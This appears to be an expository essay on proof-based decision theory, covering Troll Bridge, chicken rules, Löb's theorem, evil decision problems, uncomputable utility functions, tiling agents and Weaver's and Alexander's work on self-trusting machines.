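Abram Demski presents the best-known example in *Troll Bridge*, and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can reach its destination by crossing a bridge or wading through a stream. A troll under the bridge blows it up if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. A safe crossing has a utility of 10, an explosion −10, and the stream 0.

Demski's agent takes the action with the highest utility it can prove. PA easily proves that the stream yields 0, so the agent's program comes down to a single test:

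```
def U():
    if A() == cross:
        if PA is inconsistent:
            return -10
        else:
            return 10
    else:
        return 0

def A():
    if PA proves "if A()=cross then U()=10":
        return cross
    else:
        return stream
```

As with the reversed chocolate offer, this test doubles as a chicken rule: if PA refuted crossing, the agent would cross.

PA is consistent, so the bridge would hold. But PA proves that it would not. Let ψ be the sentence "if A()=cross then U()=−10".

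1. Suppose PA proves ψ, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10. PA then proves two utilities for crossing, so it proves A()≠cross.
3. PA can check its own proof that crossing yields 10, and it knows from the agent's code that such a proof makes the agent cross. So PA also proves A()=cross, and is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U()=−10.
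5. So if PA proves ψ, then ψ is true. PA can reproduce this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves ψ.

Demski's version applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. A commenter objected that this is not valid in general. Step 5 avoids this problem by applying the theorem to the whole conditional ψ.

PA is sound, so it does not prove that the agent won't cross, because the agent would respond to such a proof by crossing. It also does not prove that the agent won't take the stream, since the agent does take it. Each action therefore has exactly one provable utility, −10 for the bridge and 0 for the stream. The agent wades through the stream and gets 0, while a program that simply returned "cross" would get 10.

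### Is this the wrong kind of "if"?

The bridge explodes only if PA is inconsistent, so ψ amounts to "if the agent crosses, PA is inconsistent". This is equivalent to "if PA is consistent, the agent takes the stream", which is a true and sensible prediction. But ψ is a much odder description of what crossing would lead to, because crossing a bridge can't make PA inconsistent.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents the original puzzle, without the troll, and compares the mistake with one that causal models are built to avoid. In these models, arrows run from causes to effects. To see what would happen if a variable had a different value, we cut the arrows leading into it and let the change affect only what lies downstream. The agent's proof search is a cause of its action, so cutting that arrow would block the inference from "the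 agent crosses" to "the search succeeded", and with it the inference to PA's inconsistency. According to the post, logic does not yet have a good equivalent of this operation. The post describes uncertainty about whether the action yields the good or the bad outcome as acceptable, but the agent's certainty of the less plausible outcome as surprising.

Demski thinks the agent goes wrong by treating its own action as an observation. Evidential decision theory does the same, because it rates an action by what the action would be evidence for. The standard problem case for this theory is the Smoking Lesion, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking is a sign of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency takes the place of the lesion. One commenter argued that a bystander who knows the code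 and sees the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but that the agent should not use the bystander's conditional to decide.

For Slepnev's agent, which has an explicit chicken rule, the provable utility of crossing depends on the order of its list of actions, even when the troll and the bridge stay the same. If crossing comes first, PA proves ψ by much the same argument as before, so the provable utility of crossing is −10 and the agent takes the stream. If the stream comes first, an inconsistent PA would prove that the agent doesn't take the stream, and the chicken rule would make the agent take it immediately. So if this agent crosses, PA is consistent and the bridge holds. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that crossing yields 10, and the agent crosses. The agent has not proved that PA is consistent, only that its crossing would imply it.

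### Is the agent right to be cautious?

A commenter under *Troll Bridge* retold the agent's reasoning in a way that makes it sound sane. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means it has proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent reasoner can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up, and the agent had better not cross.

This is a good defence of the choice, because Demski's agent acts only on proof and has no proof that the bridge is safe, whereas the stream guarantees 0. Another commenter added that the agent is reasoning correctly about the kind of agent it is. It wants logical certainty and is not to blame if none is available. Demski agrees that staying off the bridge makes sense for such an agent. He objects to the −10 because, in his view, the agent ought to be uncertain about what crossing would lead to.

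He illustrates the complaint with chess. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. But she thinks that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so she decides against it. The commenter objected that a player whose skill varies from day to day may have good reason to expect more mistakes after a bad-looking move. Demski conceded the point, but he still rejects the inference when the move looks bad *only* because of the mistakes expected to follow it. He was less sure that the proof-based agent reasons this way, because its inability to prove the bridge safe might count as an independent reason.

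According to Demski, some defenders of proof-based decision theory are willing to say that the agent controls whether PA is consistent, and he takes this to be the crux. The two orders of Slepnev's list make that position hard to defend. Its defenders would have to say that one agent can make PA inconsistent by crossing, while another agent with the same theory, bridge, and two actions cannot, only because its actions are listed in the opposite order.

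### Would it help to weigh the risk?

An agent that acted on probabilities could cross as a calculated risk. Demski therefore describes one that is certain of whatever PA proves and otherwise compares expected utilities, taking the stream if they are equal. It also has a chicken rule, which makes it cross or take the stream if it assigns that action a probability of 0. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule.

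Suppose there is a proof that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses. Its expected utility would be −10 for crossing and 0 for the stream, so expected utility can't be the reason it crossed. The chicken rule must have made it cross, so the troll blows up the bridge. Therefore, if there is a proof that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof. The agent is then certain that the bridge will explode if it crosses, so it takes the stream.

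The agent refuses to cross whatever the size of the payoffs. If the penalty for an explosion were only 0.000001, crossing would be worth it unless the chance of an explosion was above 99.99999%, but the agent would still refuse. The defence of the cautious agent does not apply to this one, which was supposed to take sensible risks. Demski regards its choice as an outright mistake.

A commenter objected that a reasoner with limited time might never find the proof, and would then cross. Demski replied that the proof is short, and that an agent which respects proofs gives up its uncertainty once it finds one. He describes, without giving the mathematics, a learning agent that crosses safely for a long time, collecting 10 at each crossing, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops. Random exploration doesn't help the agent if the troll also punishes random crossings. Demski thinks this troll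 is a fair extension of the others, because exploration and the chicken rule are both meant to make the agent take actions it would otherwise never take.

One can tailor a troll in this way to almost any agent design. When a commenter pointed out that the original proof fails if the agent crosses by default, Demski proposed a troll that also punishes default crossings, though he had not checked the new proof in detail. He grants that the examples are outlandish but says they are meant to test theories of what an action would lead to. The chicken rule keeps agents from falling for ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common, but agents that follow it can fall for this one. Demski leaves open whether we need a better theory of what actions would lead to or should accept that Troll Bridge is too hard.

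### Worlds that react to the chicken rule

Forum contributors had been questioning the rule since at least 2013, when *A problem with "playing chicken with the universe" as an approach to UDT* appeared. A later example in provability logic does not rely on the troll's interest in consistency. In it, action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 unless PA proves that the agent will not take action 1, in which case action 1 yields 0.

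A program that simply takes action 1 gets 10. An agent with the chicken rule takes action 2 and gets 5, whatever the order of its list. To see why, suppose PA proves that action 1 yields 0, and suppose the agent takes action 1. It cannot have chosen 0 over 5, so the chicken rule must have applied. Then PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, and in that case action 1 does yield 0. PA can carry out this argument itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves that action 1 yields 0.

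The chicken rule causes this. It ensures that PA refutes no action, so the agent can suppose that it takes action 1 without contradiction. But PA can also prove from the agent's code that, if the agent rates action 1 below action 2, it would take action 1 only because of the chicken rule. The supposition "I take action 1" therefore implies "PA has refuted action 1". This does no harm in Newcomb's problem, because the contents of the boxes don't depend on what PA proves, but here the payoff does.

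Benson-Tilsen's guarantee for the rule does not cover this case, because he assumes that PA can prove the real utility of every action. The real utility of action 1 is 10, and PA does not prove that. Checking for uniqueness would not reveal the error either. PA proves only one utility for each action, so an evaluator who relied on the "fully informative" condition would wrongly conclude that the agent had chosen optimally.

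*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* starts from a variant of the five-and-ten problem in which the prediction comes from observation. The agent pictures the number it is about to select just before choosing, and at no other time, so a brain scan can show that it will select 5. The chicken rule protects against such evidence only if the evidence enters S. If the evidence enters S, then S proves that the agent won't take 10, the rule makes the agent take 10, and the scan turns out to have been misleading. If the evidence stays outside S, the utilities in S remain unique, but anyone who has seen the scan and reasons by material conditionals can again derive any utility for taking 10.

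"Evil" decision problems, first described by a contributor called drnickbone, cause a different kind of loss. The world program computes what a chosen decision theory would do in the same problem, then returns 5 if the agent does that and 10 if it does anything else. The payoff depends only on the agent's action, so the problem is fair by one common standard. But an agent that follows the chosen theory always gets 5, even though a very simple program that takes another action gets 10. Every decision theory has an evil problem, including the theory behind Slepnev's agent.

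In 2015 this argument was formalized in provability logic. A proof-based agent facing its own evil problem can prove that the calculation inside the world program gives the same result as its own decision. It therefore assigns 5 to both actions, correctly in this case, because the calculation would match whichever action it took. Another program in its place would earn 10, but the agent's lower payoff doesn't come from an error about utilities. The other program would earn more only because the old agent's decision would remain in the world program, like the separate predictor P() in Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem.

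Tossing a coin whose result the world program has no access to would help against this version. But with three options, the world program can reward whichever one an agent using the chosen theory is least likely to take, so the agent picks the rewarded option at most a third of the time.

### Actions with no provable utility

In all these examples, S proves a utility for every action. Slepnev's agent gives up if S doesn't, which happens mainly in games. From the rules of the Prisoner's Dilemma, S can prove a payoff for each *pair* of moves. But a consequence statement mentions only the agent's own move, so S must also prove what the opponent does if the agent makes that move. This is trivial if the opponent is a copy of the agent, but it may be impossible if the opponent is a different program.

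Suppose the opponent cooperates exactly if a certain sentence R of arithmetic is true. By Rosser's version of Gödel's theorem, we can choose an R that PA can neither prove nor disprove, even with ¬Con(PA) as an extra axiom. Suppose also that the agent uses PA and has cooperation first on its list. As we saw, PA plus ¬Con(PA) then proves that the agent takes this first action. If PA could prove a utility for cooperating, PA plus ¬Con(PA) could therefore prove which utility the agent receives, and from this whether the opponent cooperates, which would prove or disprove R. So PA proves no utility for cooperating, and the agent gives up. Yet defecting against this opponent gives the agent exactly 1 more than cooperating, 3 instead of 2 if R is true and 1 instead of 0 if R is false.

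One might want the agent to defect without knowing either payoff. A commenter under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested requiring only one action whose utility is provably at least as large as every other action's. In the discussion of *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, Slepnev considered something similar, where the agent would prove that one action yields less than whatever the other yields. He thought that the obvious way of writing this does not work, and wondered whether there was an impossibility result. The difficulty is that U() has only one value, while the comparison requires its value if the agent cooperates and its value if it defects. S cannot compare these unless it can assign a number to each.

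The other repair that a commenter proposed to Slepnev was to count every missing utility as 0, but this makes the choice depend on an arbitrary zero point. If action 1 provably yields 5 and action 2 has no provable utility, the agent takes action 1. If we subtract 10 from every payoff in the world program, the agent compares −5 with 0 and takes action 2.

Barasz and colleagues showed with FairBot and PrudentBot that programs with different source code can cooperate. But these programs test only for particular proofs about the opponent and do not compare the utilities of their own actions. Slepnev had a similar reservation about earlier solutions for agents without oracles, which worked only because their designers had favoured one outcome in advance. The discussion did not settle what his own agent does against an opponent that cooperates only if both provably make the same move. Slepnev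 first argued that the agent would give up, but withdrew the argument after a commenter found a mistake in it. The commenter then thought cooperation more likely than before.

### When the agent cannot tell which utility is larger

An agent may be unable to choose an action even if it has one correct utility for each. Slepnev's agent has to find the highest utility, which is easy when the utilities are whole numbers or fractions. In 2012, *Rational vs. real utilities* objected that the agent could fail there if utilities are real numbers, such as π.

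The agent can compare two fractions by a fixed procedure because fractions have a standard form. Real numbers don't, and very different definitions may describe the same one. If ordinary programs compute two real numbers digit by digit, a halting oracle can determine whether the digits ever differ. But in Slepnev's model the world program may use the oracle too, and no oracle can answer every question about programs that consult it.

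Which of two utilities is larger may also depend on the decision itself. Let x be 4 if the agent takes action 1, and 3 if it takes action 2. Suppose the agent has proved that action 1 yields x and that action 2 yields 3.5. To find out whether x is more than 3.5, it would have to know which action it will take.

The proposed repair is the agent described earlier, which looks for lower bounds such as "if A()=1 then U() is at least 3.1" and, when its time runs out, takes the action with the highest bound it has found. The bounds must be fractions in standard form, which rules out expressions like x and ensures that the agent can always compare them. There is also always a fraction between any two different utilities. If action 1 yields π and action 2 yields 3, a long enough search will find a proof that some fraction between 3 and π is a lower bound for action 1.

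The time an agent needs depends on the utilities. If action 2 yields 3.14 instead, and the agent has only proved a lower bound of 3.1 for action 1 when its time runs out, it takes action 2 and loses about 0.0016. It cannot avoid a time limit by waiting for the best bound, because there is no largest fraction below π. Slepnev had turned to the oracle largely to avoid this sort of limit, and suggested trying to remove this one too.

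Another commenter proposed using upper bounds as well as lower ones, so that the agent could act as soon as the ranges for its actions no longer overlapped. The author replied that he had tried this first and that it fails in Newcomb's problem. If S quickly proves A()≠1, it also proves that action 1 yields exactly 0, and the agent takes both boxes and gets 1,000. The original repair uses only the highest bound for each action, so a false low bound doesn't cause this problem. A false high bound would make the agent act, which would show that S is unsound.

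The commenter answered that the chicken rule would keep the spurious range out, and the author came to accept that the method could work with that rule. He still saw an advantage in his own version, which needs a time limit but no chicken rule. The version with ranges also fails when two actions are equally good, because their ranges always overlap, however narrow they become, and the agent never acts.

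## Can an agent recognise its own values under a different definition?

Real-valued utilities are a problem because very different definitions can describe the same number. Whole-number utilities have the same problem, because the agent starts with a definition of its utility (the world program) rather than the number itself.

Suppose the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, so that U() returns 1,000,000. Let K() be a program that always returns 1,000,000. K() and U() then define the same number. But an agent that used K() in place of U() would find a utility of 1,000,000 for both actions and have no reason to prefer either. If it broke the tie by taking both boxes, U() would return 1,000, and the two programs would no longer define the same number.

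Nesov therefore uses the word "preference" for the definition of the utility, not the utility itself. The agent can learn how the utility depends on its action only from the definition. Any axioms that determine the utility's value can serve as the definition, so it need not be a program.

He adds that it doesn't matter how the agent defines its own action either, so long as the definition is correct. However, correctness isn't enough. For an agent that takes one box, "the action is 1" is a correct definition, but an agent that used it would immediately prove that it doesn't take action 2, and could then prove any utility for action 2.

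### Program or function?

In the discussion of *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Nesov described preference as a fixed program that computes utility. A commenter objected that preference seems to belong to the function a program computes. Many programs compute the same function, but Slepnev's agent reasons about source code. With finite resources, it may prove things about one program that it can't prove about another, even if both would return the same result whatever the agent did.

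Nesov replied that preference is the program. A program without inputs defines a single constant, not a function, and what matters is how it defines that constant. He planned to generalise from programs to logical theories. The commenter thought this would make the choice of definition much less arbitrary, though one would still have to choose among many deductive systems. Nesov said he would not settle which one to use.

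The function the commenter had in mind assigns a utility to each action. For Nesov, the agent has to find this function, so the problem can't start with it. But the commenter was right that the choice of program can matter. Suppose V() is another program that returns the same number as U(). If S proves V()=U(), every provable consequence statement about U() is also provable about V(), by substitution. An agent with a provability oracle then finds the same utilities from either program. An agent with a limit on proof length may not, because the proof of V()=U() may exceed the limit. If S doesn't prove V()=U(), even an agent with an oracle may find different utilities.

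### Replacing the world program

The agent itself can also write a new definition of its utility, because the statements it has proved about consequences can replace the world program. A reader asked why Nesov would want this replacement, since the original axioms better reflect how the agent reasons. Nesov answered that the agent does start from those axioms, and that the replacement shows what its reasoning achieves. The utility, which was defined separately, is now expressed in terms of the action.

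For Newcomb's problem, we can write the replacement as a program:

```
def T():
    if A() == 1:
        return 1000000
    else:
        return 1000
```

T() contains no boxes and no predictor. S proves T()=U(), because both programs return 1,000,000 if A()=1 and 1,000 otherwise.

Let W() be the program for the table described earlier, with five billion for action 2. W()=U() is true if the agent takes one box, but the two programs would return different values if it took both. S can therefore prove W()=U() only if it proves A()≠2. For an agent with an oracle and the chicken rule, a sound S doesn't prove this. So S proves that T() equals U() but not that W() does, although both equalities are true. For the same reason, it can't prove K()=U().

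Once an ordinary program has returned 1, however, S proves A()≠2 and therefore all three equalities, so provability no longer distinguishes the right table from the wrong one.

### Is there a general test?

Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. "Returns the same utility as U()" is such a property, so no general test for it exists.

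For any program M, we can define V() to run M and then return whatever U() returns. V() returns the same utility as U() if M halts, and returns nothing if M runs forever. We could therefore use a general test of whether two definitions give the same utility to decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do.

If we know that both programs halt, we can run them and compare the results, but this does not help an agent that is still deciding, because running U() involves running A(). The comparison would also show only whether the programs give the same result for the action the agent takes, as K() and U() do. The agent needs to know whether they give the same result for every action.

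*Rice's theorem*, an article on the Alignment Forum, explains that the theorem applies to facts about a program's final answer, not its procedure. For example, we can tell whether a program halts within five steps by running it for five steps. The theorem also rules out only a test that works for all programs, so a particular pair of programs may be easy to compare.

Nesov gives such a pair in his discussion of the predictor P(), which always returns what A() returns but has different code:

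```
def U2():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if P() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if A() == 1 else box1 + box2

def U3(action):
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if P() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if action == 1 else box1 + box2

def U4():
    return U3(A())
```

Because U3 takes the action as an input, the agent may compare U3(1) with U3(2), repeating the naive agent's mistake of leaving the prediction unchanged. Nesov proposes substituting A() for that input, which gives U4(), and then working out from scratch how the result depends on the action.

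S can prove U4()=U2() by replacing the call to U3 with U3's code and "action" with A(). The proof doesn't depend on what A() or P() returns, so it works for any agent. To prove that U2() equals the original U(), S also has to prove P()=A().

### A true identity that S cannot prove

Sometimes S cannot prove that two definitions agree even though they would agree whatever the agent did. Let U′ equal U() if S is consistent, and 0 if it is not. In Newcomb's problem, S proves that U() is positive, since it is either 1,000 or 1,000,000. If S is consistent, U′=U() is true. But S can't prove it:

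1. Suppose S proves U′=U().
2. S also proves that U() is positive, so it proves that U′ is not 0.
3. By the definition of U′, S proves that if S is inconsistent, U′ is 0.
4. S therefore proves Con(S), which a consistent theory cannot do.

If S is sound, it can't prove U′≠U() either, since that is false.

No ordinary program can compute U′ by checking whether S is consistent, but the same gap can arise between ordinary programs. Suppose the possible actions are all the natural numbers, and one program returns a positive utility for each. To evaluate action n, a second program checks all proofs in S of up to n symbols. If it finds a contradiction, it returns 0, and otherwise it returns the same utility as the first program. If S is consistent, S can prove that the programs agree on any particular action by carrying out the check, but it cannot prove that they agree on every action, because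 this would again imply Con(S).

Replacing U() with U′ may not be harmless, even when the two are equal. Suppose that S is sound, that we give U′ to Slepnev's agent with the chicken rule, and that the agent checks action 1 first.

If S were inconsistent, the oracle would report that S refutes action 1, and the agent would take action 1. So if the agent takes action 2, S is consistent and U′ is 1,000. S can prove this, so S proves that action 2 yields 1,000. For action 1, the Troll Bridge argument applies. If S proved that action 1 yields 0, the agent would take it only because of the chicken rule, which would mean that S is inconsistent and U′ is 0. By Löb's theorem, S therefore proves that action 1 yields 0, and the agent takes both boxes and gets 1,000.

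The threat now comes from the definition of utility, not from a troll. The same design takes one box and gets 1,000,000 when U() is its definition, even though U′=U() is true in both cases. An agent that accepted only provably equal definitions would rightly refuse U′ here.

### Does an agent need a utility function it can compute?

So far, utility has been a single number with a definition. Decision theorists more often start with a function that assigns a utility to every way the world could be. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski argues that a rational agent does not need to be able to compute such a function, or even have one.

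He argues against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical description of the universe, which we can write as an infinite string of bits. Utility is a function of worlds, and it must be computable, meaning that some program can read the string and print the utility to any accuracy we ask for. The program has to stop, so it reads only finitely many bits, and the bits it has not read can change the utility only slightly.

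Demski gives an example that breaks this requirement. An agent gets 10 if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. Each world is a string with a 1 for the day of the press and a 0 for every other day. No program can compute this utility function, because it would have to print roughly −10 for the string of all zeros after reading finitely many bits, say 500. It would then print the same for a world in which the agent presses the button on day 501, where the right answer is 10.

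An agent can still have coherent expectations about the button. Demski uses a theory due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which assigns probabilities and utilities directly to events, such as "the agent presses the button on day 3". It doesn't require any complete worlds. The utilities have to fit together when we divide an event E into the cases where A is true and where it is false:

U(E) = [U(E and A) × P(E and A) + U(E and not A) × P(E and not A)] / P(E)

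Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 1/4 to pressing the button on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, 1/16 to day 3 and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing it. Its expected utility is 0. If day 1 passes without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button falls to 1/3, and the expected utility to about −3.3. After day 2, these become 1/5 and −6. The agent can compute each of these numbers without inspecting an infinite string. Demski notes that the agent would in fact press the button immediately.

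zulupineapple, a commenter, objected that Demski had made the example difficult by choosing a bad description of the world. If all that matters is whether the agent ever presses the button, there are only two outcomes, and the utility function is trivial to compute. The difficulty then moves into the probabilities. Demski replied that an agent observes individual days, so a description with only two outcomes cannot represent what it sees. He also gave a harder version in which each day brings its own reward, but no reward matters as much as eventually pressing the button. He conceded, however, that his post had shown only that there is a plausibly more useful alternative to one particular view, and not that utility functions are a mistake.

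In a review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy doubted that moving the difficulty into the probabilities helps in general. Suppose someone picks a program at random, and a press occurs on day n exactly if the program halts after n steps. We can compute the probability of any finite sequence of days. But the probability that a press ever occurs is the probability that a random program halts. This is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. The expected utility is then uncomputable, as the utility function was. Demski's example works because he chose convenient probabilities.

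Kosoy also questioned whether anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. Functions like the one for the button may have no best policy. For example, if each day of delay adds a small benefit, waiting one more day before pressing always beats pressing now, but waiting forever is the worst choice. Demski answered that he did not want to exclude preferences that people may really have, and that an agent without a best policy could still aim to limit its losses.

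Another commenter rejected the assumption that an agent must evaluate its utility to use it. For example, a general cannot use everything he knows to calculate the probability of winning a war, but he can often tell which of two actions makes victory more likely.

Proof-based agents already work without computing their utility. For example, we can define U as 10 if the agent ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. S can easily prove from this definition that pressing the button today yields 10, although no program can compute the utility of every possible world. Proving a utility for waiting is harder, because S would have to prove whether the agent ever presses the button on a later day, which requires predicting the agent's later decisions.

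## Would a stronger theory or probabilistic reasoning supply the missing self-knowledge?

An agent can rely on its later decisions without predicting them if it knows that it acts only on proofs and that its theory, S, proves only truths. It can learn the first fact by reading its source code. The second fact, the soundness of S, would also make its utilities unique, but S cannot prove even its own consistency. One possible remedy is to give the agent the soundness of S as an axiom.

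### Adding consistency as an axiom

Let S₀ be PA, and let each Sₙ₊₁ be Sₙ plus Con(Sₙ), an axiom stating that Sₙ is consistent. If PA is sound, all the new axioms are true, so every theory in the sequence is sound. But a machine can still recognise the axioms of each theory, so Gödel's theorem still applies. For example, S₅ proves Con(S₄) but not Con(S₅).

We can also combine all these theories into one, S*. A contradiction in S* would use only finitely many axioms, so it would already be a contradiction in some member of the sequence. S* still cannot prove its own consistency. It proves that each member is consistent, but it uses a different axiom for each one and never proves the single statement that all the members are consistent.

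We can add Con(S*) and keep extending the theory. In 1939 Turing showed that suitably extended sequences contain a proof of every true statement of the form "no number has this property", provided a machine can check the property. The uniqueness of the agent's utilities is a statement of this form. But Turing's construction encodes the statement in its description of the axioms, so we can tell that the resulting theory is sound only if we already know that the statement is true.

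Adding a theory's own consistency to its axioms doesn't work. The diagonal lemma lets us define a theory R whose axioms are those of PA plus the sentence "R is consistent". R then proves its own consistency in one line, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

If an agent's chicken rule takes the shortest refutation, moving its search from PA to S₁ lets it prove that its previous version had unique utilities, but not that its current version has them.

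### Agents that approve their successors

The same obstacle arises when an agent must decide whether to build another agent. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve building very similar agents with the same goals. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called these tiling agents because the design repeats like tiles.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if S proves that the action achieves a goal G. It considers building a successor that uses the same theory, goal and rule. To approve the successor, it has to prove that building it achieves G:

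1. From the successor's code, S proves that the successor takes an action b only if S proves "if the successor takes b, then G".
2. To get from there to G, the agent needs the principle "if S proves this sentence, the sentence is true", for every b that the successor might take.
3. Each of these is an instance of the soundness scheme. By Löb's theorem, S proves the instance for b only if it also proves "if the successor takes b, then G" directly.

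The agent would therefore have to work out for itself, in advance, that every action the successor might take achieves G, even though it may be building the successor to avoid that work.

A successor with a weaker theory avoids the problem. Let T₀ be PA, and let each later theory be the previous one plus its soundness scheme. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The agent that uses T₀ cannot approve a successor in this way, so the line ends after three successors.

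One workaround replaces the number with a symbol, κ, which stands for a natural number that the theory never specifies. All the agents then use the same theory, and each can approve the next. According to a comment under *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, these agents think they might be inconsistent after κ steps, and accept this only because their goal is that the world will be safe for at least κ steps.

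The workaround does not make uniqueness provable either. Under the theory's axioms, its own proofs are reliable if κ > 0, so it proves "if κ > 0, this theory is consistent". It therefore can't prove that κ > 0 unless it is inconsistent. An agent that uses the theory can prove that if κ > 0, its utilities are unique, but it can't remove that condition.

### Trusting a proof without seeing it

Löb's theorem also blocks much simpler kinds of trust. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a machine that is allowed to perform some action once it has proved a sentence A in a theory S. It builds an assistant that searches for proofs in S, and the assistant reports finding a proof of A. The machine can then conclude that S proves A, but not that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it can already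 conclude that the check will succeed.

A programmer could partly fix this by letting the machine act on "S proves A" as well as on A, but the fix fails for general statements. For every number g, S proves that g is not the code of a proof of 0=1. S can even prove that it proves all of these sentences, because either g is not such a code, which S can confirm by a finite calculation, or it is, in which case S is inconsistent and proves everything. Yet S can't prove the general statement that no number codes a proof of 0=1, since this is Con(S).

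The same holds for the utility of the first action on the agent's list. S can rule out each possible proof of a wrong utility individually, and it can prove that it can do this for all of them, but it cannot prove that no such proof exists.

Weaver's solution adds a new predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. One axiom states that if A, then A is assertible. Others allow ordinary reasoning about assertible sentences, such as inferring that a general statement is assertible if every instance of it is. Weaver leaves out the principle "if A is assertible, then A", because accepting it would mean affirming that all proofs are valid, including those that use the principle itself. He also does not assume the law of excluded middle for sentences about assertibility.

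These omissions let the system avoid the liar paradox. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would not be assertible, by definition, but it would be assertible by the first axiom. So L is false. With the missing principle, we could then argue that L is not assertible, because otherwise it would be true. But this conclusion is L itself, so we would have a contradiction.

Weaver shows that the extended theory, S+, proves that all its theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. Weaver also shows that if S is sound, S+ never proves a false sentence of arithmetic and never proves that such a sentence is assertible.

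The claim about consistency is weaker than it sounds, because it can be proved without any evidence that S+ is in fact consistent. If S+ is consistent, the first axiom makes its consistency assertible. If S+ is inconsistent, it proves everything, so everything is assertible, including its consistency.

An agent that searches for proofs in S+ can therefore prove that the uniqueness of its utilities is assertible, at least if its chicken rule takes the shortest refutation, but it cannot prove that its utilities are unique. Weaver adds a rule that if the agent may do something after proving A, it may also do it after proving that A is assertible. An agent instructed to go ahead once it has proved that its utilities are unique could then go ahead. This is safe if S is sound, but if S is PA plus ¬Con(PA), S+ proves that 0=1 is assertible, and the rule then permits anything that a proof of any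 statement would permit.

Weaver considers it much harder to approve successors that act on their own than ones that only report proofs. His solution again uses unspecified numbers, this time an endless series in which each is one greater than the next. No actual natural numbers fit this description, although every finite part of it is consistent. He thinks some oddity like this is probably unavoidable unless the problem changes.

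### The knower paradox

Perhaps we should ask what the agent *knows* rather than what it can prove. Whatever is known is true by definition, whereas an arbitrary theory may prove falsehoods. Anyone who understands the word "know" also knows that whatever is known is true. In 1960, David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed in *A Paradox Regained* that these seemingly harmless assumptions lead to a contradiction.

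Let D be the sentence "the negation of D is known". Kaplan and Montague's argument needs the following assumptions:

- If ¬D is known, ¬D is true.
- The previous assumption is itself known.
- Whatever follows logically from known sentences is known.

Suppose D is true. Then ¬D is known, so by the first assumption ¬D is true. This contradicts the supposition, so D is false. We have derived ¬D from the first assumption and the definition of D. Since both are known, ¬D is known. But this is what D states, so D is true after all.

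A sound theory S avoids the paradox when we replace "known" with "provable in S". The first assumption then holds, but the second fails, because S doesn't prove the relevant instance of its soundness scheme. Giving up the second assumption for knowledge seems odd, because it would mean that someone can know things without being able to know that they are true.

### Which machine am I?

Another way out is to restrict self-reference. Kaplan and Montague treat knowledge as a predicate that applies to the code numbers of sentences, so the diagonal lemma can produce D. William Reinhardt (1985) instead used an operator K, which goes in front of a sentence as "not" does. The diagonal lemma doesn't apply to K, so a machine can consistently know that everything it knows is true. Reinhardt asked whether it can also know that it is a machine.

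*A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) states the results in epistemic arithmetic, a system in which the machine knows every logically valid sentence. If it knows φ and "if φ then ψ", it knows ψ. If it knows φ, it knows that it knows φ. Everything it knows is true, a property called factivity. The machine also knows all these principles and the axioms of PA.

Let W_e be the set of numbers that program number e eventually lists. There are two ways to say that a program generates the machine's knowledge:

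- ∃e K∀x (Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e): for some particular program, the machine knows that this program lists exactly the numbers x for which it knows φ(x).
- K∃e∀x (Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e): the machine knows that some program does this.

For example, let φ(x) be "program x runs forever". A machine that knows its own code can work out which program lists exactly the programs that the machine knows run forever. A machine of the second kind knows only that such a program exists.

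Reinhardt proved that the first scheme is inconsistent with epistemic arithmetic. Once the machine knows its code, it can replace "I know φ" with "program n lists the code number of φ". The replacement is a predicate of code numbers, so the diagonal lemma applies to it and the knower paradox returns.

Reinhardt conjectured that the second scheme, which he called the strong mechanistic thesis, is consistent with epistemic arithmetic. Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000, using results about infinite ordinal numbers. So a machine can know that everything it knows is true and that it is some machine, provided it does not know which one. In *Fast-collapsing theories* (2013), Alexander gives a version of the result with weaker assumptions about knowledge.

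Alexander's own theorem covers the other option, showing that the first scheme is consistent with epistemic arithmetic if we remove only the machine's *knowledge* of factivity. Everything the machine knows is still true, and it knows exactly which program lists its knowledge, but it doesn't know that what it knows is true.

He constructs this machine with a method similar to quining. For each number n, he takes a set of axioms that includes PA, the remaining principles of knowledge, and the statement that program n lists the machine's knowledge. Another program can list everything that follows from these axioms. Kleene's recursion theorem, the fixed-point theorem behind quining, guarantees that for some n, program n itself lists exactly these consequences. For this n, the statement about the program and all the other axioms are true, so the machine knows only truths.

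The agent A() resembles Alexander's machine because it has its own source code and a full description of S. If the machine knew that its utilities were unique, it would know that the program listing its knowledge never lists 0=1. By Gödel's theorem, it does not know this.

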